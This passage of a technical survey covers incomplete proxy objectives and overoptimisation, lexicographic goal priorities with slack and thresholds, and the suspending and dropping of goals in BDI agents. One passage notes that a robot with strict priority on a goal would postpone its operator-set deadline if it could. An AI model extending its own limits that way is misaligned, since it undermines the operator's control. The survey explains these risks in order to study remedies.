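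Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they include only revenue and engagement in the objective because those are easier to measure. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose that none can fall below zero and that the system starts as follows:

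| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 19.5 |
| Best possible state | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

Initially, optimizing the incomplete objective benefits everyone. The system uses spare resources first, and even its early trades that reduce diversity and well-being are worthwhile because it has plenty of both. It then continues past the best state until total utility is lower than when it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted a similar rise and fall for their own version, and total utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes they included in the objective.

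Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Write $\rho(s) \le 0$ for the requirement that state $s$ stays within the available resources. For every utility level $u$, the set

$$\{\,s : \rho(s) \le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s) \ge u\,\}$$

must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, nobody can keep changing the world in one direction without eventually running out of resources or making things worse than $u$. If this holds, and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising the proxy eventually pushes utility down to any chosen level or below. The result doesn't depend on the method of optimisation. The condition also works in reverse: if the set is unbounded for some $u$, there is at least one proxy that the robot can pursue indefinitely while utility keeps returning to $u$ or higher.

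Diminishing returns are one way to meet the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. The set is compact if utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, and each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed minimum of resources.

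*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies the argument to economic growth. An AI system maximises one part of human consumption and ignores another, such as fresh water or breathable air. The ignored part uses resources and adds nothing to the objective, so the system cuts it to the minimum. But if existing technology can't separate the two parts, the system has to provide both. The omission then does no harm, and testing would not reveal it, until somebody discovers how to separate them.

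### Proposed remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to make the robot keep the omitted attributes at their current levels. Any gain on the proxy is then a real gain, provided the proxy assigns the included attributes the same value as the person does. The recommender would stop at a total of 19.5, because going further would require reducing diversity or well-being.

A NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) objected that holding omitted attributes constant suits only a world in which nothing else changes. If the height of a growing tree is an omitted attribute, the robot has to keep cutting the tree to hold it at the same height. The robot also needs some way to avoid affecting attributes that nobody has listed.

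The second remedy is for the person to revise the proxy at regular intervals. If the robot may destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy, revision guarantees nothing, and switching the robot off at once gives the best guarantee. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces omitted attributes only as far as its gains require. The person puts the most sensitive attributes into the proxy, lets the robot make a small improvement, and then chooses again. Each step raises utility if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. In the recommender, revenue and engagement remain the most sensitive attributes until all four attributes reach 5, and the person should stop the robot at that point.

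Combining the two remedies reaches the best state under somewhat stronger assumptions, including diminishing returns. At each step, the proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes and the robot holds the rest constant, so the robot moves resources from where they do the least good to where they do the most.

These remedies require knowledge that the person may not have, because finding the most sensitive attributes requires knowing how utility responds to all of them. The same referee pointed out that somebody who knew this could give the robot the true utility function. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, makes a similar objection and suggests the less demanding rule of stopping the robot when things start getting worse and then looking for a better proxy. The person only has to know whether utility is rising or falling, though even that can be hard to tell because harm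 may appear late. A fall in utility may also have nothing to do with the robot.

### When the conclusion fails

The second theorem allows for cases where optimising an incomplete objective leaves people better off than before. Neth gives an example in which utility is the sum of happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. A robot that maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. Utility therefore falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the world started at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if it started at (2, 2). Because beauty can't fall below zero, the second world loses only 2 of it, which is less than the 2.25 or so it gains in happiness.

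Sometimes the incomplete objective even leads to the best possible state. In another of Neth's examples, two attributes compete for the same 5 units of resources, and the one that the proxy includes is worth twice as much per unit as the one it omits. Every unit of resources the robot moves from the omitted attribute to the included one is therefore an improvement. Driving an attribute to its minimum does damage only if the best possible state would have kept more of it.

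Neth also argues that the compactness condition excludes reasonable cases, because it rules out any utility function with a worst possible level, and overoptimisation can occur even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires every best state to have at least some of an omitted attribute, so the robot's final state can't be one of the best. Actual Balance requires that the world already has some of an omitted attribute, and that every feasible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the present one. The robot then leaves people worse off than if it had done nothing. The start at (3, 3) meets Actual Balance, but the start at (2, 2) doesn't.

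Actual Balance is the more useful test because it depends on the world as it is and requires only a judgement about which states are better, not exact utilities. But all these results concern where the robot ends up, not how soon the decline begins, and a robot that stops early may do only good.

An incomplete objective is dangerous only if the robot can also affect what the objective omits. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that whether an incomplete objective is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the available actions. A thermostat's objective omits almost everything its owner cares about, but the thermostat can only turn the heating on and off.

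The problem remains even when an agent's goal includes every attribute people value, because the weights may still be wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that care about everything people care about but trade the attributes off differently. Suppose people value $2a + b$ and the agent maximises $a + 2b$. If $a$ and $b$ compete for 10 units of resources, the agent puts all 10 into $b$, and people get a value of 10 instead of the 20 they would get from putting all 10 into $a$. The whole allocation switches from $a$ to $b$ as soon as the agent's weight on $b$ exceeds its weight on $a$.

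Cross and colleagues proved a general version. If a feasible state is one in which no attribute can rise without another falling, then some objective that rises with every attribute will lead a powerful enough optimiser to it, even if people value that state very little. In their example, an agent running a restaurant cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but may still spend its whole budget on cheap ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely. The proof shows that such objectives exist, but not how likely an agent is to acquire one in training. They nevertheless take it as a reason to limit how hard an agent optimises, for instance by having it choose from a top fraction of its options instead of always taking the one with the highest score.

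## Goals given infinite value for a time

Sometimes an operator wants one goal to come before all others until the agent achieves it or an emergency passes. Until then, no amount of success at the other goals makes up for doing worse on the top one. The other goals keep their values, but the agent uses those values only to choose between plans that do equally well on the top goal.

Suppose the robot can use at most 12 units of energy. It normally does A, which has a net benefit of 3, because B and C together have a net benefit of only 2. If the operator gives C overriding value, the robot chooses between doing C alone and doing B and C. It does B and C, because adding B uses 2 more units of energy and brings a benefit of 6.

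A brief priority can have lasting effects. Suppose the priority lapses as soon as the robot arrives at C. A trip that includes both A and C costs 13, so the robot can no longer visit A, and it ends the day with a net benefit of 2 instead of 3.

Any finite value above 5 for C has the same effect as an infinite one. If C is worth $w$, doing B and C scores $w - 2$, which is more than the 3 for doing A whenever $w$ is above 5.

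### Three ways to put a goal first

The operator can make C a hard goal until the priority ends. The planner then rejects every plan that leaves C out. If a landslide closes the road to B and C, the planner finds no plan, even though the robot could still do A.

A second way is to give C a very large finite value, such as 1,000. The planner needs no changes, and if the road closes, the robot does A. But the operator has to choose a number large enough for the rest of the problem. A value of 1,000 puts C first among the present errands, but it wouldn't if somebody added an errand worth 2,000.

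The third way is lexicographic priority, a ranking in which any gain on a higher goal outweighs every gain on lower ones. It works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters match. If each plan has a list of scores, with the top goal first, plan $u$ beats plan $v$ when

$$u_1 = v_1,\ \dots,\ u_{k-1} = v_{k-1} \quad \text{and} \quad u_k > v_k$$

for some position $k$. If the road closes, every plan does equally badly on C, so the planner compares the other scores and the robot does A.

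*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) compares the three approaches on a route-finding problem. An agent wants a short path to a target, but a danger zone lies in the way. With lexicographic priority on safety, the agent goes all the way round the zone. With a finite penalty for each stretch of path inside the zone, it takes a shorter path that cuts through part of it. With a constraint, it may do either, depending on how much exposure the constraint allows.

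### Infinite value under uncertainty

Giving a goal literally infinite value stops working when the agent can't be sure of success. An agent that maximises expected value multiplies a goal's value by the probability $p$ of achieving it, and $p \times \infty$ is infinite for every $p$ above zero. A plan with a 90% chance of achieving C therefore ties with a plan that has a 1% chance. Subtracting each plan's cost doesn't break the tie, because infinity minus any finite cost is still infinite. The agent can rule out plans with no chance of success, but it has no basis for choosing among the rest.

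Lexicographic priority fixes this by comparing the probabilities themselves. The agent first finds the plans with the highest chance of achieving C, then picks the best of those by its other goals and costs.

Giving C a finite value $w$ also avoids the tie, but $w$ may have to be large. Suppose the robot can raise its chance of completing C from 0.90 to 0.91 by taking a route that costs 3 more. The increase is worth $0.01w$, so the robot takes the safer route only if $w$ is above 300. If the route raised the chance by only 0.001, $w$ would have to be above 3,000.

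The three methods then compare as follows. The hard goal here requires the robot to be certain of completing C.

| Situation | C as a hard goal | C worth 1,000 | C first lexicographically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost limit of 12, no uncertainty | B and C | B and C | B and C |
| Road to B and C closed | no plan | A | A |
| Chance of 0.90, or 0.91 for 3 more | no plan | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Chance of 0.900, or 0.901 for 3 more | no plan | 0.900 | 0.901 |

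The operator could relax the hard goal to require only a 90% chance of completing C. The planner would then choose the cheaper route in both of the last two rows, because exceeding the requirement adds no value to a plan.

A finite value may be enough for a particular problem, although no finite value handles every possible difference in probability. If the agent has a finite number of plans, the operator can divide the largest difference that the other goals and costs could make by the smallest difference in the chance of achieving C. Any value for C above the result puts C strictly first. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a single number may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. But the operator has to know both differences, and a new route could change either.

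### The axiom that strict priority gives up

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms behaves as if it gave each outcome a number and maximised the probability-weighted average. The axioms concern preferences between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity requires that if it prefers lottery A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Under Independence, mixing the same third lottery into two others in the same proportion doesn't change which of them the agent prefers.

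Lexicographic priority breaks only the fourth axiom, Continuity. This axiom requires that if an agent ranks $p$ above $q$ and $q$ above $r$, it considers some gamble between $p$ and $r$ exactly as good as $q$. For the robot, let $p$ be completing A and C, $q$ completing only C, and $r$ missing C. If C has strict priority, a gamble between $p$ and $r$ is worse than $q$ if it carries any risk of missing C and better than $q$ if it carries none, so no gamble is exactly as good as $q$.

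In 1954, Melvin Hausner proved that an agent can give up Continuity and keep the other three axioms. Its preferences then correspond to a list of numbers for each outcome instead of a single number. The agent compares the probability-weighted averages of these lists lexicographically, so a later number matters only when all the earlier ones are tied. Strict priority is therefore compatible with most of the standard theory of rational choice.

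Shakerinava and colleagues extend Hausner's result to agents that make a sequence of decisions. They add an axiom, Memorylessness, under which past events don't affect the agent's preferences about the future, except for events that end the matter altogether. The utility of a sequence that begins with event $e$ and continues with events $\tau$ then has the form

$$u(e \cdot \tau) = r(e) + \Gamma(e)\,u(\tau)$$

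Here $r(e)$ is a list of rewards, one for each priority level, and $\Gamma(e)$ is a matrix that determines how much future rewards count. All entries above its diagonal are zero, so later success on a lower-priority goal can never raise the score of a higher-priority one.

Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how many levels of priority an agent needs. Shakerinava and colleagues describe a case with exactly two. Their Safety First axiom assumes an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. The agent first compares plans by the probability of avoiding this outcome, and compares expected utility only if those probabilities are equal. In one example, an agent passes up a high reward because the path towards it is riskier. From another starting point, both paths are equally risky, and the agent goes for the reward.

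If missing C is the worst outcome for the robot, this version treats all ways of missing C as equally bad, so once the road to C closes, the robot has no reason to do A rather than stay at the depot. To avoid this, the second score must still count what else the robot achieves when it misses C.

Strict priority has an advantage over constraints for agents that act in an uncertain world. When an agent maximises one objective subject to a limit on the average of another, the best rule for choosing actions may require randomness and may depend on where the agent starts. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that lexicographic agents, like agents with a single objective, always have a best rule that needs no randomness and works from every starting point. Their proof assumes that the agent discounts later events on every objective. The probability of disaster in the Safety First case isn't discounted,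 so the proof as it stands doesn't cover that case.

### How a priority begins and ends

*Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967) gave an early account of how one goal can take over from another. Simon assumed that human thought can deal with only a few things at a time. The simplest way to handle several goals is then a queue, in which each new goal waits until the current one is finished. A queue is adequate if the goals take up a small part of the available time and each one arises well before it becomes critical.

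Some needs are urgent, so Simon added an interrupt system with two parts. One part monitors more or less continuously for urgent conditions while the person works on something else. The other stops the current activity and switches to the urgent goal. The person may later resume the interrupted activity or abandon it. Simon thought this mechanism had the properties people usually ascribe to emotion.

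In Simon's account of hunger and thirst, each need grows with the time since the person last satisfied it, and interrupts other activities when it reaches a threshold. The need with the smaller reserve generally grows faster. Similarly, the robot might put recharging ahead of all errands once its battery falls to 20%. If that priority ended at 21%, the robot would leave the charger almost at once and soon have to return. A priority therefore usually has to end under a different condition from the one that starts it, such as a charge of 80%.

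A surprise can also make an agent prioritize a goal. In *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila, 2013), a collection of workshop papers, Bobrow, Brinn and colleagues describe a simulated driver that predicts the effect of each of its actions and compares the prediction with the result. Its main goal is to follow a route, with safety goals in the background. When the driver starts to turn a corner on ice, the car doesn't respond as predicted. A version of the driver without this check turns the wheel further, as it would to correct its course on a dry road, and crashes into a building.

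The version with the check suspends the route and puts the safety goals first. It steers in the direction of movement and brakes until it regains control. By then it has missed its turn, but it still has its destination stored, so it can plan a new route. It also classifies ice as a hazard and drives around the next patch.

Here the priority ends when the car regains traction, which the driver can detect reliably. Bobrow and colleagues present the driver as a brief demonstration that divides goals very simply into foreground and background. The demonstration shows how the mechanism works, but not how often such a driver would avoid a crash.

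Priorities can also depend on where the agent is. Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, give each type of situation, or context, its own lexicographic order. For example, a warehouse delivery robot normally puts speed first, but it puts avoiding damage first on slippery tiles and staying out of the workers' way first in narrow corridors. The contexts are also ranked, and this ranking determines which order the robot uses in a place that belongs to two of them.

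The planner works out what the robot should do everywhere under each order, as if that order applied to the whole warehouse. It then builds a single policy by taking the action for each place from the context that applies there. Policies that each make sense on their own can conflict when combined this way. If the normal policy sends the robot straight across the slippery tiles, and the policy for the tiles sends it back off them, the robot would go back and forth forever.

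Rustagi and colleagues check for such cycles by giving the destination a value of 1 and every other place 0. The planner then repeatedly passes each place's value back to the places from which the policy leads to it. The robot can't reach the destination from any place whose value is still 0 at the end. To repair the policy, the planner keeps the actions of the higher-ranked contexts fixed and recalculates those of the lowest-ranked context involved. If that doesn't remove the conflict, it recalculates the next context's actions too, and so on up the ranking. In the warehouse, the policy for slippery tiles outranks the normal one, so the planner would look for a normal route around the tiles.

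They tested the method in three simulated settings: a warehouse, a taxi service and an underwater robot that collects samples near coral. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the agent reached its goal, averaged over 100 trials in five versions of each setting.

| Method | Underwater | Warehouse | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual orders, with repair | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Contextual orders, without repair | 88.4 | 83 | 95.2 |
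| Learned policy with changing weights | 62.4 | 94.1 | 98.6 |
| Contextual orders with repair, contexts learned from an expert | 97.2 | 96.4 | 62.8 |

Without the repair step, the contextual method did worse in two of the three settings than a neural network that used weights instead of strict orders. In a test in a mock warehouse, a real robot failed to reach its goal when the planner skipped this step.

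The last row describes agents that had to infer from ten expert demonstrations which context applied where. Their policies contained no cycles, yet the taxi reached its goal in only 62.8% of trials, with large differences between trials. The check only establishes that the agent has some chance of reaching the goal from every place, and that chance may be small. The method also assumes that a policy without cycles exists, but there may not be one if the agent has the contexts wrong. Even an agent that plans well therefore depends on recognising when a temporary priority applies.

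### Locking in a goal during the search

A planner can also give a goal overriding importance within part of its search. Actions later in a plan may undo a goal that has already been achieved, and the planner then has to achieve it again. Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Goal Commitment in Planning*, let the planner prevent this by committing to a goal once it is achieved. No later action in that branch of the search can then undo the goal, even if undoing it would help achieve other goals.

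The method rewrites the problem, much as Keyder and Geffner did for soft goals. Each action that achieves a goal gets a second version, called a commit action, which also marks the goal as permanent. Actions that would undo a permanent goal become unavailable. The plan must end with every goal marked permanent, except those that held at the start. The ordinary version of each action remains, so the planner can still achieve a goal temporarily and commit to it later.

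Committing to a goal too early leads to a dead end. Suppose a cook has a dirty pan and wants a fried egg and a clean pan. Frying requires a clean pan and leaves it dirty, so the cook has to wash, fry and wash again. If the planner commits to the clean pan after the first wash, it can no longer fry the egg in that branch and has to return to one where it washed the pan without committing. This wastes time but doesn't prevent it from finding a plan. *A Planning Compilation to Reason about Goal Achievement at Planning Time* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work with a slightly different design, proves that every solvable problem remains solvable after the rewriting, and that the cost of the best plan stays the same.

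In the first version of the work, Pozanco and colleagues ran a fast planner on 1,816 standard problems, with and without commit actions. It solved 1,521 with them and 1,593 without. The results varied greatly by type of problem. Commit actions raised the number solved from 11 to 18 out of 20 in one Tetris-based set, and lowered it from 20 to 0 in another set. They improved plan-cost scores in 30 of the 64 sets and worsened them in 21. In block-stacking problems, some plans cost a fifth as much with commit actions as without.

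The benefit depended on how often the planner had to back out of a commitment. Pozanco and colleagues divided the number of commit actions the planner tried by the number in the final plan. When this ratio was below 10, the rewritten problem was faster to solve in 163 cases and no faster in 149. When it was 10 or more, the rewritten problem was faster in 66 cases and slower in 1,438. These counts cover all 1,816 problems, so they apparently include some the planner never solved, and the figure of 1,438 probably overstates the damage from bad commitments.

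The later version changed the treatment of actions that achieve one goal while undoing another. On a different collection of 1,767 problems, the planner solved 1,637 in their original form and 1,598 after rewriting. It solved every problem, with or without commit actions, in the set where they had previously done very badly. In Tetris, however, commit actions lowered the number solved from 17 to 10. Pozanco and colleagues conclude that the rewriting adds no overhead, but a second planner, which guarantees an optimal plan, also solved fewer problems with it (887 instead of 917). Because both the design and the problems changed, we can't tell from the two sets of results which kinds of problem suit commit actions.

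A planner can undo some bad commitments by returning to an earlier branch, because it has not yet acted on them. An agent that has already acted may be unable to go back, as when the robot arrives at C and can no longer reach A.

### Tiny gains and slack

An agent with strict priorities will sacrifice any amount of its lower goals for the smallest improvement in its top goal. The robot would give up all its other errands to raise its chance of completing C from 0.9000 to 0.9001. In a realistic environment, almost every action slightly changes the chance of achieving the top goal, so two actions rarely tie exactly on that goal, and the lower goals almost never affect the agent's choice. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be uncommon.

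The usual response is to allow slack, a small loss on the top goal that the agent accepts for the sake of the others. Shakerinava and colleagues credit Wray and colleagues (2015) with a planning method that allows slack, and the tolerance that Skalse and colleagues use in reinforcement learning works the same way. With a slack of 0.01, the robot accepts a 0.90 chance of completing C when the best available is 0.91, and saves 3 units of energy.

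Slack can add up if the agent applies it at every decision. Skalse and colleagues prove that the eventual loss on the top goal is at most

$$\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\tau$ is the slack at each decision and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which determines how much each later step counts. If $\tau$ is 0.01 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the loss could be as large as 1, or 100 times the slack. For a goal whose score is a probability, that guarantees nothing. An operator who wants to lose at most 0.01 overall would have to set the slack at each decision to 0.0001.

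Slack can also make a choice depend on plans that the agent doesn't pick. Suppose the robot gains a third route to C, with a 0.92 chance of success and an extra cost of 50. The 0.90 route is now more than 0.01 below the best, so the robot rules it out. It picks the 0.91 route, and its cost is 3 higher than before, although nothing about the first two routes has changed.

A fixed threshold avoids this. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets a level for each goal except the last, above which improvement brings no benefit. With a threshold of 0.90 for C, the robot takes the cheapest of the three routes, but the operator again has to know roughly what is achievable. Thresholds and slack are closely related. *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) cites a result by Pineda and colleagues that a planning problem with constraints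 can be restated as a series of lexicographic problems with slack.

Slack can't partly relax the priority of a goal that the agent is certain either to achieve or to miss. With a cost limit of 12 and no uncertainty, the robot's chance of completing C is 1 if it goes there and 0 if it does A. The robot therefore still goes to C with any slack below 1, and a slack of 1 cancels the priority.

### Two overriding goals

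If the operator gives both A and C overriding value and keeps the cost limit of 12, the robot can't do both. Making them both hard goals leaves the planner with no plan. Giving each an infinite value produces a tie between A alone and B and C. If each is worth 1,000, A alone scores 993 and C alone scores 994, so the robot abandons A merely because the trip to C costs 1 unit less. (It then adds B, which raises its score to 998.)

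A lexicographic order settles the conflict because it doesn't allow two goals to rank first together. The robot does A if A is first, and B and C if C is first. But somebody has to choose that order, and the robot will give up the lower goal entirely for even a small gain in the higher one. Rustagi and colleagues face the same choice at a higher level when they rank contexts, and they note that such rankings often reflect the subjective judgement of experts and have serious ethical implications.

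### An end condition that never comes true

Suppose C has strict priority until the robot completes it. The road is closed, but there is a 1% chance that a crew will clear it before evening. If the robot does A first, it won't have enough energy left for C, so its chance of completing C falls to zero. It therefore waits at the barrier all day and most likely achieves nothing. A slack of 0.01 would let it do A instead, but it would still wait if the chance of the road reopening were 5%.

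Simon listed four conditions under which a person might stop pursuing a goal: achieving it, achieving it well enough, running out of time or patience (which he called impatience), and trying a certain set of methods that all fail (discouragement). The first two don't help the robot at the barrier, because both require at least some success. Discouragement helps only if the robot has a limited set of methods and can tell when each has failed, and waiting for a road to open has no obvious point of failure. A time limit always works. If the priority on C expires at noon, the robot can still do A in the afternoon.

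The robot must not be able to change that deadline as part of its plan. While C has strict priority, the robot prefers any plan that makes C even slightly more likely, so it would postpone the deadline if it could.

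## Suspending, resuming and dropping goals during execution

An agent that sets a goal aside after starting work on it has more to keep track of than a planner that leaves the goal out of its plan. A delivery agent, for example, may already have a parcel on board and a customer waiting. If it resumes the goal later, it needs a record of where it stopped.

Researchers have worked out these details mainly for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. A BDI agent stores beliefs about the world, desires or goals, and intentions, which are the goals and plans it has committed to. It repeatedly updates its beliefs, reviews its goals and plans, and acts. Many BDI agents take their plans from a library that a programmer wrote in advance. An agent that stores a goal separately from the plan for reaching it can lose the plan and keep the goal. *Dynamics of Declarative Goals in Agent Programming*, by van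 Riemsdijk, Dastani and colleagues, points out that such an agent can respond to a failed plan by trying another one or by waiting for circumstances to improve.

### The life cycle of a goal

Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, in *Operational Behaviour for Executing, Suspending, and Aborting Goals in BDI Agent Systems*, follow goals from adoption to disposal. Their example is a team of three robots, Alpha, Bravo and Charlie, that search for survivors of an air crash. The robots have three types of goal. A perform goal is a task to carry out, such as searching an area, and is complete as soon as one of its plans is. An achieve goal is a state to bring about, such as having a survivor at the base, and the agent has to plan again if a plan runs to its end without bringing that state about. A maintenance goal is a condition to keep true, such as having enough charge to get home.

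At any moment, each goal is in one of four states:

| State | What the agent does about the goal | Where the goal can go next |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Nothing yet; it is still deciding | Active (or Waiting, for a maintenance goal), Suspended |
| Waiting (maintenance goals only) | Watches for the condition to fail, or for signs that it will | Active, Suspended |
| Active | Plans and acts; for a maintenance goal, pursues a recovery goal | Suspended, or back to Waiting after a recovery |
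| Suspended | Keeps the goal on record without acting on it | Pending, Waiting or Active |

The agent can also discard a goal from any state. A suspended goal can't return to a more advanced state than the one it left, so a goal suspended while Pending has to go back to Pending, where the agent decides whether to pursue it.

For each goal, the agent stores an identifier, the goal's content, its state, its current plan, and rules for when to change its state. When the agent suspends a goal, it adds a reconsideration condition, which specifies when to look at the goal again. Thangarajah and colleagues describe this condition as a note from the agent to itself. When the agent reconsiders the goal, it has five options: reactivate it and continue the old plan, restart it by ending the old plan and returning it to Pending, suspend it again, abort it, or drop it.

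In the prose description, the agent may resume a goal before its condition comes true, but under the formal rules, the goal returns only if the condition is true and the agent has also decided to resume it.

Alpha's search goal goes through this process four times. Its plan is to search ten parts of an area in order and then return to base. During part 2, Alpha finds a survivor with a broken leg. It suspends the search, keeps the remaining plan (parts 2 to 10, then home), and attaches the condition "survivor at the base". It then adopts the goal of getting the survivor there and calls Bravo to help carry him. When they arrive, the rescue goal is achieved, so Alpha discards it. The search's condition is now true, so the search moves to Pending and then to Active, with a step added at the start of the plan to travel back to part 2.

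During part 5, Bravo calls for help, and Alpha suspends the search again. Before Alpha gets there, Bravo reports that the survivor is already at the base. Alpha aborts the goal of helping and goes back to part 5. It suspends the search a third time, during part 8, to help Charlie. Afterwards it has 30 minutes of battery left and would need at least 15 to get back to where it was. Its maintenance goal, which has been in the Waiting state all day, becomes Active and produces a goal to recharge. Alpha suspends the search a fourth time, recharges, returns to part 8 and finishes.

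If Alpha had dropped the search at each interruption and adopted it again afterwards, it would have restarted from part 1 every time. Keeping the stored plan avoids repeating the earlier parts, but the plan may be out of date, for instance if Charlie has searched part 8 in the meantime.

Suspending a maintenance goal is riskier than suspending a search. The agent aborts any recovery goal that the maintenance goal has produced, and it doesn't monitor the condition until the maintenance goal returns to the Waiting state. If Alpha suspended its battery goal to concentrate on a rescue, it would stop any recharging in progress and could run out of power without this goal triggering a return home.

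### What the agent checks before it resumes

An earlier paper, *Suspending and Resuming Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2008), lists reasons for suspending a goal. Most are conflicts or obstacles: two goals need the same money, no plan currently applies, or the user asks the agent to stop. Another reason is that waiting may save effort. For example, a software assistant might be buying a laptop and booking a trip, with both tasks ending in an invoice to the same office. It can hold the first task until the second reaches that step, then submit both invoices together. Similarly, the delivery robot saves energy by doing errands B and C on one trip.

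When an agent resumes a goal, it must check whether its old plan still makes sense. Thangarajah and colleagues distinguish pre-conditions, which must hold when the agent chooses a plan, from in-conditions, which must hold while the plan runs. By default, the agent checks only the in-conditions when it resumes, because it chose the plan before the interruption. If an in-condition is false, the agent aborts the plan and looks for another.

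Suppose the assistant is filling in a conference registration form, which requires an open web session, and the session expires while the goal is suspended. The assistant aborts the plan and finds no alternative in its library, so the goal fails, even though logging in again would have been enough. A programmer can prevent this by attaching a resume method to the plan. This procedure runs before the plan continues and, in this case, opens a new session.

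Skipping the pre-conditions can also cause trouble. The delivery robot might have chosen its route because a road was open, while its programmer listed the open road only as a pre-condition. If a landslide then closed the road while the trip was suspended, the robot would resume the trip without rechecking the road and drive up to the barrier.

Other systems handle the problem more crudely. JAM, an older agent architecture, rechecks the conditions under which the goal applies (its context) and drops the goal if they no longer hold. Jadex, a Java platform for BDI agents, ends all of a goal's plans when it suspends the goal. This stops the agent from resuming a stale plan, but also discards its progress, which would have set Alpha back considerably.

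Harland, Morley and colleagues (2015) argue in *Aborting, suspending, and resuming goals and plans in BDI agents* that an agent should not automatically resume a suspended goal when the condition for resuming it comes true, because the goal may no longer be worth pursuing even if the plan is still sound. A more important goal may have become available at the same moment, or the money for a planned trip may have run out.

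### Aborting and dropping

Harland and colleagues use "drop" for stopping work on a goal, and "abort" for stopping and then cleaning up. So dropping a goal is the same as aborting it with an empty clean-up procedure.

In their example, Alice wants to submit a paper to a conference, and a software assistant, CALO, handles the paperwork. CALO has obtained a paper number from her company and asked her manager to clear the paper for publication. When Alice puts the paper on hold, CALO suspends the goal and withdraws the clearance request, because the company clears only work in progress. When she resumes work, CALO sends a new request. Later she learns that she can't attend the conference, so CALO aborts the goal by withdrawing the request and telling the registry that the paper number is obsolete. If CALO had dropped the goal without taking these steps, the manager might have kept reviewing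 the paper.

An agent aborts a goal from the bottom up, so each plan has to wait until its subgoals have finished their own clean-up. It suspends a goal from the top down, starting with the main plan, because that plan's suspend method may treat the subgoals differently from one another. For example, the method might abandon a subgoal that is easy to redo and let another run to completion because it is nearly done and uses no resources.

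Aborting a plan doesn't always end the goal. Suppose Alice is promoted while she is waiting for clearance, and people at her new level don't need a manager's approval. CALO aborts the plan of asking the manager, withdraws the request, and keeps the goal of getting clearance. It then uses another plan, which is only to register a form.

A clean-up procedure only has to leave things in a stable state and recover whatever resources it can. It doesn't have to undo the agent's actions, because some can't be undone, such as sending an email or burning fuel, and trying to reverse an action may do further harm. Harland and colleagues assume that these procedures never fail and that nothing interrupts them. They acknowledge that this isn't realistic, and that without some further mechanism, an agent whose clean-up fails stops cleaning up.

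A planner that weighs the value of goals against the resources they use must also count the clean-up needed after dropping a goal. If the robot is already carrying the parcel for errand C, and returning it to the depot would take 3 units of energy, then dropping C loses the value of the errand and uses those 3 units. The penalties for skipping errands in a plan made that morning would not include this energy.

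### Removing a goal or making it inactive

The life cycle specifies how to suspend or drop a goal, but not which goals to suspend or drop. Two formal systems handle this choice in very different ways.

De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, present a programming language called GOAL. An agent written in GOAL keeps a set of beliefs and a set of goals, both as logical statements. If $\Gamma$ is the set of goals, the action drop($\varphi$) changes it to

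$$\Gamma \setminus \{\psi \in \Gamma : \psi \models \varphi\}$$

which means that the agent removes every goal $\psi$ that entails $\varphi$, or in other words every goal that it couldn't achieve without making $\varphi$ true.

Suppose the delivery robot has the goal "A and C". In GOAL, it then also has A and C as separate goals, because an agent's goals include whatever follows from each goal and the agent doesn't already believe. Dropping a goal also removes every goal that would make it true if achieved, so the robot loses more goals when it drops a less demanding one. If it drops C, it loses C and "A and C" but keeps A. If it drops "A and C", it loses only the combination and can still do each errand separately. If it drops "A or C", it loses all of these goals, because doing either errand would make "A or C" true.

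In GOAL, a goal disappears when the agent believes it has achieved it, or when a rule written by the programmer drops it. The agent doesn't keep a copy, so a dropped goal returns only if the agent adopts it again. Conflict alone doesn't remove a goal, so an agent can have the goals of being at home and being at the movies, and may achieve one after the other.

In *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, Khan and Lespérance (2010) make the agent resolve conflicts between its goals itself. The agent ranks all its goals and, starting from the top, activates each one that is compatible with what it knows and with the goals it has already activated. It leaves the rest inactive and repeats the process after every event.

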